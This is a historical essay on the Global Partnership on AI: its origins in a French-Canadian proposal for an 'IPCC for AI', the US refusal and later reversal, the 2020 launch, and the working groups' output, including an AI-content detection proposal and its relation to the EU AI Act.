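# The Global Partnership on AI: how France and Canada founded it and what became of it

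## The French and Canadian proposal for an international panel on AI, 2016 to 2018

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments and outside experts study how to develop and use artificial intelligence responsibly. France and Canada conceived it in 2018, and fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. Since July 2024, its members have run it jointly with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In European Union law, "GPAI" instead stands for "general-purpose AI".

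The idea developed within the G7, a group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A different member presides each year, hosts the summit and the ministers' meetings around it, and has considerable influence over the agenda. The G7 has no permanent staff, so an idea from one presidency lapses unless the next one takes it up. The G7 often relies on the OECD for the work between meetings. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 countries with its own staff, and it produces policy analysis and non-binding standards.

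France proposed an "IPCC for AI", hoping to give it the kind of authority held by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The G7 governments approved the IPCC's creation in 1988, according to the École de Paris du management, a French management forum, and it sits under two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Its scientists do no new research for it, but review published studies and tell governments what they show and how certain the findings are. This work has great prestige, especially in France. In *Réunion des experts du GIEC au Quai d'Orsay*, the foreign minister, Barrot (2025), described the Paris Agreement of 2015 as built on the IPCC's assessments.

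### Why France and Canada

Two researchers in Canada, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, had done much of the early work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which modern AI rests. The federal government was spending 125 million Canadian dollars on a national AI strategy, managed by the research organisation CIFAR, with institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal. CIFAR's *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018) also pointed to work on ethics, including a draft Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, whose sponsors had unveiled its preamble in November 2017. Local politics also played a part. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a retrospective on the partnership, notes that Montreal is in Quebec, a province that matters a great deal in Canadian elections.

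On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron presented a national strategy, AI for Humanity, based on a report for which the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani had led more than 300 hearings. The government committed 1.5 billion euros of public money to the strategy over the presidential term. The aim, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's press kit *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), was to lift France into the leading group of a field that the United States and China dominated. In an interview summarised in Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018), Macron spoke of a "winner takes all" race and predicted that citizens would demand to know what lay behind the algorithms in their lives.

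Testimony by Bertrand Pailhès, the official who coordinated France's AI strategy, helps explain why a country competing in AI would want an international panel. He told a parliamentary hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* (2019), that the strategy mainly aimed to keep the economic value of AI in France and to assert a European ethical model against political influences from Asia and commercial ones from North America. He also cited a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing 13.5 billion dollars over three years. France could not match that, but it could compete on ethics without outspending other countries, and co-founding a panel was a way to do so.

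Canada had similar motives, and Pailhès mentioned that it wanted to establish Montreal in this area. Brookings adds that Macron got on well with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and that both governments saw the panel as a check on the more free-market American approach. Brookings made that judgement six years later, but it fits what Macron was saying in 2018.

### From Takamatsu to Montreal

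G7 ministers had been discussing AI for two years by then. The ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, for the first time in about 20 years, according to *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, brought eight draft principles for AI research and development. The Japan Times (2016) reported that they included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. She asked the G7 to lead an international discussion towards non-regulatory, non-binding guidelines, rather than to adopt her principles, and the other countries agreed, according to a presentation by Tsuchiya (2018). In Turin the next year, under Italy's presidency, ministers added the phrase "human-centric AI", which appears in nearly every text that followed.

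Canada hosted the G7 innovation ministers in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018, where they issued a statement on AI. The G7 (2018) text is mostly about growth, with trust and inclusion as the conditions for it. The ministers opposed unjustified rules that force companies to store data locally or hand over source code, and they favoured voluntary technical standards led by industry. As next steps they chose more dialogue, convened by the OECD, and a conference in Canada that autumn for governments, companies and researchers, but they did not propose a panel.

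Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France held it in 2019, according to the G7's *Chairs' summary* (2018) of the Montreal meeting. Some accounts of the partnership get these dates wrong. Brookings, for example, puts Canada's presidency in 2017, when Italy presided, and France's in 2018. When France joined Canada in the 2018 work, it knew that it would hold the presidency next.

### The call for an "IPCC for AI"

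Macron very probably called for an IPCC for AI in his strategy speech, which came one day after the Montreal statement. A press kit that the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research published on 28 November 2018 lists the creation of a "GIEC de l'IA" (GIEC is the French acronym for the IPCC) among the priorities of the March strategy. The ministry describes it as independent worldwide expertise that could inform democratic debate and monitor ethical questions. Pailhès used almost the same words at his hearing in 2019, as if both were drawing on the same text. The press kit is weaker evidence than a transcript, because it is a summary written eight months after the speech, when Macron had already used the comparison in public elsewhere. But it suggests that the idea was in the French plan about ten weeks before Canada endorsed it, although Brookings credits Canada with the proposal.

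The two governments announced their proposal jointly on 7 June 2018, the eve of the G7 summit at Charlevoix in Quebec. Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, and Frédérique Vidal, France's research minister, signed the short *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada). They called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research results and good practice in AI. The group would bring together government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society, with support from a small permanent structure, and it "must be able to work independently". Canada and France would set up a task force, open to other interested parties, to recommend the group's scope, governance and implementation. The task force would report by the end of the year and share the results within the G7.

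Bains and Vidal did not mention the IPCC, and they signed only for their two countries. The G7 summit's *Charlevoix common vision for the future of artificial intelligence* (2018) came out separately on 9 June in the name of all the leaders.

Macron made the comparison explicit on 12 November at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting held that year at UNESCO in Paris. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) promised to use France's G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence", building on the work with Trudeau. He wanted the panel to have a broad scope, with support from the OECD on innovation and UNESCO on ethics, and argued that a genuine IPCC for AI had to include ethics. He planned to bring AI specialists together in mid-2019 to lay its foundations. The panel had a political context from the start,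 as much of the speech was about finding a path between a "Californian" internet run by private companies and a Chinese one run by the state.

The conference that the innovation ministers had ordered in March took place in Montreal in early December. There, on 6 December 2018, Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, announced that the study group would become an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI); the American innovation-policy organisation SSTI reported the news the following week. The mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, went further than the June statement in several ways:

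- The panel would produce reports and assessments at the request of its members.
- It would set up working groups or similar bodies, in part to share information.
- It would follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations were doing on AI, look for gaps and improve coordination.
- It would consider AI from six perspectives: scientific and technological advances, economic transformation, human rights, "the collective and society", geopolitics and cultural diversity.
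- It might take up eight themes, which the mandate offered only as illustrations: how data are gathered and who can use them, privacy and control over data, public trust, the uptake of AI, the future of work, law and governance, human rights, and fairness and the public good.

In June the two governments had insisted on a group able to work independently, but the word "independent" does not appear in the December mandate. The mandate also drops the small permanent structure and contains no budget, list of members or procedure for choosing experts.

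### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

The comparison with the IPCC is weakest on the choice of experts. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of scientists elected by the member governments picks the authors. The June statement instead puts government experts at the core of the group, with outsiders joining them. Neither text specifies who would choose the outsiders.

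Choosing the panel's members was harder because so many AI researchers worked for companies. The French ministry's press kit lists DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Samsung among the companies that opened or expanded AI laboratories in France in 2018, and Pailhès told parliament that Google, Facebook and DeepMind had hired away many French researchers. Without company scientists, the panel would have lacked a large share of the people who understood the technology, but including them would have meant companies helping to assess the effects of their own products. Climate science has also had problems with industry, but oil companies never employed such a large share of the leading climatologists.

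Like the proposed AI panel's reports, IPCC reports begin with a decision by member governments. Government delegates also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, in the same room as the authors. This is slow and sometimes unpleasant, but it gives the IPCC much of its power, because a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it the next week. In *Ouverture du GIEC*, Barbut (2025), speaking as a French policymaker, thanked the IPCC's authors for enabling people like her to "speak the same language". Trudeau and Mahjoubi's mandate has no approval step, so experts would have had more freedom in what they wrote, but governments could have ignored it more easily.

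In 2018 there was little settled literature for the panel to assess. The G7 ministers took their estimate that AI would generate trillions of dollars a year by 2030 from PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy. When Villani asked for orders of magnitude, Pailhès gave a market forecast that he admitted many people would dispute and a productivity estimate from Accenture, another consultancy. Evidence on several of the panel's possible themes, such as trust or the public good, cannot be expected to converge as measurements of temperature do.

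This objection can be overstated. Climate science was less settled in 1988 than it is now, and two of the IPCC's three working groups study the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, relying heavily on economics and social science. An assessment can also report that experts disagree and explain why, which would have helped governments that were quoting consultants to each other. Speed was a more serious problem, because IPCC assessments come out the better part of a decade apart and AI research was already moving too fast for that.

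Politically, the comparison with the IPCC looks weakest on membership. The IPCC also began with the G7's approval, but as a United Nations body it was open to every country, and almost all of them belong to it. The AI panel had two sponsors and a plan to share results within the G7, which left out China, one of the two countries that the French government considered dominant in the field. The IPCC would have been much less useful without one of the two largest emitters. The AI panel's mandate left room for wider membership, but it also committed the panel to AI "grounded in human rights", and Macron was presenting the French approach as an alternative to the Chinese one.

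### Assessing science and guiding policy

The IPCC's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy but never prescribe it. They can describe the effects of a given amount of warming, but governments decide how to respond. Everyone involved understands where the limit is meant to be, though it is hard to keep to in practice.

The mandate of December 2018 has no such line. Under it, the panel would analyse AI in order to "guide AI policy development and the responsible adoption of AI". Assessing AI and supporting its adoption are different jobs that can conflict. If the evidence on software that screens job applicants were unfavourable, for example, an assessor should be able to report that regardless of the effect on adoption, while a body whose mission is to support adoption has a reason to soften the finding. The duty to coordinate other international efforts adds a third role, closer to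 diplomacy.

The panel's purposes were mixed from the beginning. In June, Bains and Vidal wanted a group that would work independently to identify the consequences of AI, as part of an effort to "encourage trust and promote the development of artificial intelligence". In November, Macron said that the ethics could not be left out. This was reasonable, since even a technical question like how to measure bias in an algorithm involves a choice about what is fair. But a panel can set out the ethical choices without recommending one, and the mandate does not specify whether this panel was meant to recommend choices or only set them out, which experts and governments later disagreed about.

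The vague mandate was useful at first because each prospective member could interpret it as it liked. When France took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2019, it still had five other members to persuade, including the United States, which would refuse.

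## American refusal, a new name and the launch, 2019 to June 2020

France began seeking support for the panel on 15 May 2019, when it hosted the G7's digital ministers in Paris along with colleagues from Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union had given France and Canada "expressions of interest" in the panel by the end of the meeting. The United States attended but is not listed. France passed the matter to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for the leaders in the months before a summit.

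The next day Navdeep Bains and Cédric O, France's new digital minister, published a draft declaration for prospective members to discuss. They announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) that they planned to launch the panel formally at the leaders' summit in Biarritz that August.

The draft, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists ten shared values. Most repeat the earlier texts on human rights, inclusion, growth and trust, but some are more specific. Members would encourage investment in open datasets, open models and open-source software where they could, and would protect press freedom, the rule of law and the free market. Governments that joined would also apply the values to their own development and use of AI. Bains and O proposed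 to review the declaration and the panel's governance within three years of the launch.

France went further in an undated government discussion draft on the panel's structure, *Groupe international d’experts en intelligence artificielle*. The experts would meet once a year to produce a report, on subjects that might include human rights, governance and law. Member countries would promise to take the panel's findings into account and to support them. This was a loose obligation, but the mandate of December 2018 had not required governments to pay any attention to the experts, and a government wary of regulating AI would have had reason not to sign it.

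### The OECD Principles

On 22 May, six days after Bains and O published their draft, the 36 countries then in the OECD adopted the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding Recommendation. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania joined them. More than 50 experts from governments, universities, business, trade unions and civil society had advised on the text, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*.

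The first half of the text gives five values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems. Four of them, as listed by the Michael Dukakis Institute, are inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; and robustness, security and safety. The fifth is accountability, which means that the people who design and operate a system answer for whether it works properly. The second half gives governments five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed its own principles, based on the OECD's, at Osaka, according to the OECD (2020).

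The United States adopted the Principles as an OECD member, and the Trump White House later listed them among the international documents on its AI policy. So the administration was willing to endorse shared values for AI, but it resisted the new body.

### Biarritz, August 2019

In the weeks before the summit, France was still promoting its original idea. The French G7 Presidency's *Press Kit* (2019) describes the project as an International Group of Experts on Artificial Intelligence, whose members would be independent and which would be "similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

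The leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa discussed digital matters on 26 August and issued the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). They agreed to keep exploring ways to share AI research and acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France", together with "other related initiatives".

The summit was supposed to launch the panel, but the leaders only gave it a new name and one sentence of faint support. In that sentence they "acknowledge", a weaker word than "welcome", which they use in the next sentence for the OECD's willingness to help. The French version, the G7's *Stratégie de Biarritz pour une transformation numérique ouverte, libre et sûre* (2019), is weaker still, with "prenons note" ("take note").

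The wording also did not commit anyone to join. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which scores how well governments keep their summit promises, gave every member full marks for the strategy's commitment on AI. Its criteria, set out in the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020), did not require membership of the partnership.

### Two centres and a secretariat

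Canada was the first to put up money. On 6 September Bains and Nadine Girault, Quebec's minister of international relations, announced a centre of expertise in Montreal. Byrd puts the funding at 10 million Canadian dollars over five years from the federal government and 5 million from Quebec.

France held its Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris at the end of October. Macron announced there that the partnership would have a second centre in Paris, under the national computing research institute Inria, and a secretariat at the OECD. His aim for the partnership was more modest than a year earlier, when he had promised an equivalent of the IPCC. On 30 October he hoped "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues", as reported in Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019).

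According to Brookings, the United States supported the OECD as host to keep the partnership close to the OECD's own work on AI. That may be so, but Macron announced the arrangement seven months before the Americans joined, and he had wanted the OECD's help since 2018. Brookings also notes that France and Canada would have preferred an independent institution under their own leadership, but liked the legal and administrative convenience of having the OECD as host.

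Other governments were less committed than the list from May suggested. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, told Science|Business that Japan was not taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He thought UNESCO, with members all over the world, might be a useful alternative. The talks had so far mainly involved French and Canadian officials.

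### Why the United States stayed out

The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press article published by Manufacturing Business Technology. White House officials feared damage to American technology companies, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), although the group could not regulate companies and its recommendations would be non-binding.

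The proposed body also overlapped with the OECD, which had just completed its Principles and was building an online observatory of national AI policies. A government content with that work had little reason to help set up a second organisation.

The panel had drawn similar criticism when Trudeau and Mahjoubi announced it. In *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, published in December 2018, Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the IPCC model suits climate science, where there is an objective truth to find, but cannot settle ethical questions or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept. Chivot wanted the G7 to focus on joint research between AI laboratories instead.

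The panel would have had no powers of its own, so the fear of regulation looks exaggerated if it was about the panel itself. It makes more sense as a fear that governments, having promised to support the experts' conclusions, might later write them into law. But staying out did little to protect American companies from such laws. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that companies with a global presence might have to follow rules that the other G7 countries developed without the United States.

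O responded to the Americans by pointing to China. In January 2020 he told WIRED, in remarks that The Next Web later quoted, that Western countries had "to set up some rules that must be common" if they did not want a Chinese model, in which the state might use AI to control the population. This probably did not fully reassure the administration, which was worried about common rules.

### The reversal of May 2020

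The United States held the G7 presidency in 2020. On 27 May Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, announced in the Wall Street Journal that the G7's technology ministers would agree the next day to launch the partnership. In an extract the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he accused authoritarian governments of twisting AI to violate rights and cited reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to find and punish critics of its pandemic response. He also compared membership to American support for the Prague Proposals on 5G security and the Blue Dot Network for infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*.

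As a second reason, Kratsios told the Associated Press that negotiations over the previous year had changed the group's scope, and that the Americans had insisted it would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

The narrower scope probably mattered more to the American decision to join than China or the pandemic did, because it dealt with the objection the administration had raised. Kratsios could then present the decision at home as a move against China. China can hardly be the whole explanation, since O had made the argument about China in January without persuading the administration to join. The pandemic had since worsened relations between the United States and China and given the G7 something practical to do with AI.

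### Who changed the name, and why

The G7 leaders used the new name, "Global Partnership on AI", at Biarritz on 26 August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. The French launch notice, reposted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, gives the same chronology. These dates do not fit Brookings's explanation that the name changed because the United States joined and the Trump administration did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change.

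A weaker version of the story could still be right, because the name apparently changed while officials were negotiating a text that Donald Trump's government also had to accept. France's press kit from the weeks before the summit used "International Group of Experts", a literal translation of the panel's French name, which resembles that of the IPCC. The Prime Minister of Canada still used "International Panel on AI" when reporting on a meeting with Macron ahead of Biarritz. At the close of the summit, the Prime Minister of Canada (2019) called the project "a new Global Partnership on AI". The new text contained neither the word "panel" nor the comparison with the IPCC. The motive is believable, since Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

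American pressure before Biarritz is a reasonable guess at why the name changed, but the only evidence for that motive is a retrospective account from 2024 that also gets the years of the G7 presidencies wrong. Several governments may have preferred a looser word, and "partnership" fairly described what the project was becoming. The official texts from the summit do not explain the change.

### The founding statement

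The partnership began on 15 June 2020 with fifteen founding members: the seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union, which was still completing its accession. In their joint statement, published by the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020), they promised to support AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". India and Singapore had not been among the 42 countries that adopted the Recommendation in 2019.

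The founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied projects. Experts from industry, civil society, governments and universities would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They would also study how AI could help the response to COVID-19. The OECD would host the secretariat and sit as a permanent observer on the governing bodies, a Council and a Steering Committee.

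| | Mandate of December 2018 | Joint statement of June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guide AI policy development and responsible adoption | Guide responsible development and use |
| Main output | Reports and assessments at members' request | Research and applied projects |
| Subjects | Eight possible themes, including human rights, privacy, and law and governance | Four working groups, plus COVID-19 |
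| Common values | Human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth | The same formula, plus the OECD Principles |
| Members | Canada and France, as sponsors | Fourteen countries and the European Union |
| Support | Not specified | OECD secretariat and two centres of expertise |

The most important omission from the joint statement was "policy development". In 2018 the experts were supposed to guide government decisions, but by 2020 their main job was to help put existing principles into practice. The statement also left out the yearly report and the promise to support the experts' conclusions, both of which were in the French draft. Human rights remained in the mission but no longer had their own theme, and commercialisation was now part of one.

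The Americans were not solely responsible for all this. Science|Business had reported the same four working groups in November 2019, when the United States was still refusing to join. According to Brookings, some large European countries also insisted from the outset that policy was a matter for governments and that the experts should supply practical tools.

In return, the project gained most of what it had lacked in 2018: a host organisation, publicly funded centres and the country with the largest AI companies. Biometric Update, a trade publication, overstated the case in writing that no proposal was viable without the United States, as seven other G7 and invited participants had shown interest without it. But an assessment of AI that the American government ignored would have had limited influence. France and Canada gave up some of the panel's authority for a membership that might give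 its work influence.

### The date of the launch

On 28 May 2020, the G7's science and technology ministers met by video and agreed to launch the partnership. Their declaration listed the launch among the things they "intend" to do (G7, 2020). The agreement made news because the United States had reversed its position. Some reports date the launch itself to that day. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), for example, says the partnership was "formally launched" then, with only the G7 countries as members.

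Canada announced the "official launch" on 15 June 2020, in a news release reposted by the Japan Society (2020). The OECD's policy database gives the same date in its entry *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Other sources give earlier dates. Byrd writes that Trudeau and Macron established the partnership at Biarritz, and the Italian research group KDD Lab advertised the Paris forum of October 2019 as the partnership's "formal launch pad".

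### China's absence

The founders did not mention China in their joint statement, but many people saw the partnership as a response to China. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group* called China's absence notable and described the group in its headline as "Seen As A Counter to China". Brookings later listed a desire to isolate China among the American motives for joining. Global Government Forum thought the administration feared Chinese influence inside the group, but this was a misunderstanding. China was not a member, and Kratsios was talking about Chinese companies' efforts to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations.

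The United States made explicit a rivalry that already existed. In May 2019 Bains and O had listed democratic institutions and press freedom among the panel's values, and in October Macron had said that the debate could not be left to "some governments that don't share our common values". The founding statement's reference to shared democratic values continued that approach and made it hard to imagine China joining.

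Excluding China had a drawback. At Osaka in 2019, China had endorsed the G20's principles, which drew on the same OECD Principles as the partnership. A body that included China might have found out how differently governments interpreted those principles. Without China, the partnership's members could agree more easily on what to work on, and their experts began meeting later in 2020.

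## The centres, the working groups and their results, 2020 to 2023

The Multistakeholder Experts Group consisted of 100 to 150 volunteers from universities, companies, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the partnership expected them to give about six to eight hours a month and to find funding for their own travel. They did most of their work in the four working groups that the founders had announced at the launch.

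A Council of ministers or their deputies, with every member represented, set the direction and made the final decisions. A smaller Steering Committee, with five government representatives and six from outside government, drew up the work plans. The OECD secretariat served these two bodies but stayed out of the substance of the experts' work, for which the experts relied on the two centres. The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI, which had a subgroup on the pandemic, and on data governance. The Paris centre, at Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

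### How a project came about

The Council revised the rules in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a working group proposed a project to the Steering Committee, which now had six officials and six experts. The committee combined the proposals into a yearly work plan and sent it to the Executive Council, where officials from every member met three times a year. If they approved the plan, at least three experts led each project. Governments could comment on drafts, but the working group alone was responsible for the final text.

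The 2018 mandate had left open who would choose the outside experts, and governments ended up choosing them. Each member could nominate three people. Others could apply themselves, first in 2021, when the partnership had 15 places for them. The Executive Council appointed all the experts for three years at a time, but they served as individuals and did not represent a country or an employer.

The partnership's 2022 rules retained the comparison with the IPCC. Under them, the partnership was to assess information about the effects of AI on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a phrase from the IPCC's own statement of its role. Projects were also meant to inform members' policy-making, but the rules required the partnership to focus on applying AI and putting the OECD Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Experts who hoped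 to advise governments and officials who wanted only practical tools could therefore both have cited the rules in their support.

### Money and membership

Members paid for the secretariat through voluntary contributions. Under the 2022 rules, members were expected to contribute equal shares, but contributions remained voluntary. None of this money went to the centres.

Quebec had announced its share of the Montreal centre's 15 million Canadian dollars in March 2018, to create or attract an international AI organisation, according to Research Money's *Ottawa and Quebec team up with $15-million investment to advance responsible AI*. Canada and France proposed the panel about three months later. Science Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that at the launch in June 2020 the other members had still not revealed what they would contribute.

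The centre, called CEIMIA, was a non-profit with its own board, which an Amazon policy executive chaired in 2024. By March of that year it had put more than 3.5 million Canadian dollars of seed money into projects and obtained more than 7.7 million from other sources, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report*. Most of the outside money came from the British and Singaporean governments. Britain gave 3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts (bodies that manage data on other people's behalf) and 2.1 million over three years for a database to support carbon neutrality. Singapore gave 1.5 million for a project on privacy technology.

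Membership nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were about to join in December 2020, when UNESCO became an observer, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. The partnership had 25 members by the end of 2021. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye brought the total to 29 in November 2022, according to IGF (2022), the Internet Governance Forum's record of a session on the partnership. The yearly summits took place online from Montreal in 2020, partly online in Paris in 2021, and in person in Tokyo in 2022 and New Delhi in 2023.

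### The responsible AI group

Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, were the group's first co-chairs. The group started with 30 members, 14 with technical backgrounds and 16 from the social sciences, the humanities and related fields. Academics made up 63% of the group, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020), and the members wanted a better balance.

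The group needed something to present at the Montreal summit in December 2020, and The Future Society, a non-profit, wrote the group's first large report in two months. *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* drew on seven interviews, a questionnaire and more than 400 comments on shared drafts. Two months was too short to produce the equivalent of an IPCC assessment, and the report was mainly a guide to what the group might do next.

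The pandemic subgroup had its own co-chairs and set out its plans in GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020). Two years later, the main group's four projects were pandemic resilience, a strategy for using AI responsibly on climate and biodiversity, drug discovery in the public domain, and the governance of social media, according to GPAI (2022). Chatila co-led the climate and biodiversity project.

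Bengio was still co-chair in November 2021, when the group had 35 experts from 20 countries, according to GPAI (2021). Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montreal, had replaced him by the time of the following year's report. Bengio continued to work with the social media project, which, of all the partnership's work, is the most likely to have influenced a law.

### From a detection proposal to the EU AI Act

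By 2023 the project's members were working on how people can tell whether a person or a machine produced a text or an image, a problem that affects much more than social media. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* why this matters even when the content is accurate. Schools, courts, elections and the press depend on knowing who is behind a piece of writing. Generative AI lets people submit work they have not read and lets one person publish far more than before. As the systems improve, readers become less able to recognise machine-made content themselves.

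In two papers in 2023 the members proposed making companies responsible for detection. Anyone who releases a generator to the public would first have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its output, and would also have to make that detector publicly available. A company can add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that software can recognise. It can also keep a private log of everything the system produces and check suspicious texts against it.

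The reason for a legal duty is that a company acting alone may lose customers to competitors, and a rule for every company removes most of that risk. Knott and colleagues cite a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had a detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, and had been debating for two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not.

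Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which the EU finalised in 2024, resembles the proposal. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. But the article omits the proposal's two most demanding requirements, that a company demonstrate a detector before release and that it give the public access to one.

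Knott and colleagues wrote that their proposal, along with some "allied efforts", influenced the new rules in Europe and the United States. Inma Martinez, who chaired the partnership's experts from late 2022, went further in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), writing that governments had incorporated some of the experts' solutions into "Executive Orders and AI directives". Both accounts come from people who had an interest in showing that the work was influential.

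There is some independent evidence of access to American lawmakers. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another co-author, testified at a 2023 Senate hearing that discussed identifying AI content at length. President Biden's executive order followed that October, but it only told officials to review the available tools and write guidance. In the EU, the case for the project's influence rests on timing and resemblance. Knott and colleagues do not name a lawmaker or an amendment that connects the article to their project, and others were pressing for similar measures, including the companies behind C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, had already required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The project probably helped move the duty from the people who publish AI content to the companies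 that build the generators, but it was one of several influences.

The rule has also attracted criticism since the EU produced a code of practice to implement it. An article in Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, called the code sensible on several points but objected to Article 50(2)'s premise that detection is a technical problem companies can fix, arguing that detection depends on context and politics and needs continuing work led by regulators. This objection also applies to the partnership's proposal, although Knott and colleagues had predicted an arms race between detectors and people trying to evade them.

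### The other three groups

The data governance group produced the clearest technical result. It worked with Singapore's media and technology regulator and Nanyang Technological University on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse sensitive data without seeing the individual records. They tested whether protected data could reproduce the results of an existing pandemic model. Le Peuch (2024), in *2023 GPAI Summit*, reports that the results were nearly identical to those from the original data at an aggregate level, but a method can get national totals right and still be inaccurate for small groups. The project was a demonstration, and a health ministry would need much more before relying on it. Still, it was close to what the founders had meant by bridging theory and practice, and a member government had paid for it.

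The future of work group planned to continue an observation platform for AI in the workplace, a project on fair work and a "living laboratory" for trying out AI at work (GPAI, 2022). Its most definite result was a recommendation that governments consider how to give workers a say in decisions about adopting AI, including through co-determination, in which employees share formal decision-making power with management. But the partnership was not well placed to speak for workers. In 2023 only 2% of its 150 experts, about three people, came from trade unions, while 21% came from industry.

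The innovation and commercialisation group worked on obstacles facing companies, especially small ones. Its intellectual property team joined the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and Duke University in holding workshops on standard licences for data and AI models. A company that wants to use someone else's dataset often has to negotiate terms from scratch, and standard terms would make this cheaper. By late 2023 the workshops had done preparatory work on such terms, but companies did not yet have a finished set.

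### The Brookings diagnosis

Andrew Wyckoff wrote the September 2024 Brookings commentary on the partnership. According to his CV, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023), he directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from 2009 to July 2023, and his directorate hosted the partnership and one other outside body. He therefore saw the partnership's problems at first hand, but he was also judging a body that had competed with his department for experts and attention. He concluded that the OECD had done better.

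Wyckoff argued that Canada and France kept too much control. In his view, their two centres organised all the substantive work, other members felt little ownership, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute. This is too strong as a description of the formal arrangements. Officials from all the members approved every work plan, any member could block a significant outside collaboration, and the OECD contributed experts to the working groups.

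But the centres had the staff and much of the project money, and Montreal's centre, CEIMIA, had a national purpose as well as an international one. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and it measured its success partly by the share of projects with a Canadian partner, which was 56% by 2024. It also took a delegation of Canadian companies and institutes to the Tokyo summit. It is normal for a centre funded by Canadian taxpayers to promote Canadian work, but this supports Wyckoff's point about ownership. The members did not appoint a third centre, at the research institute NICT in Tokyo, until December 2023.

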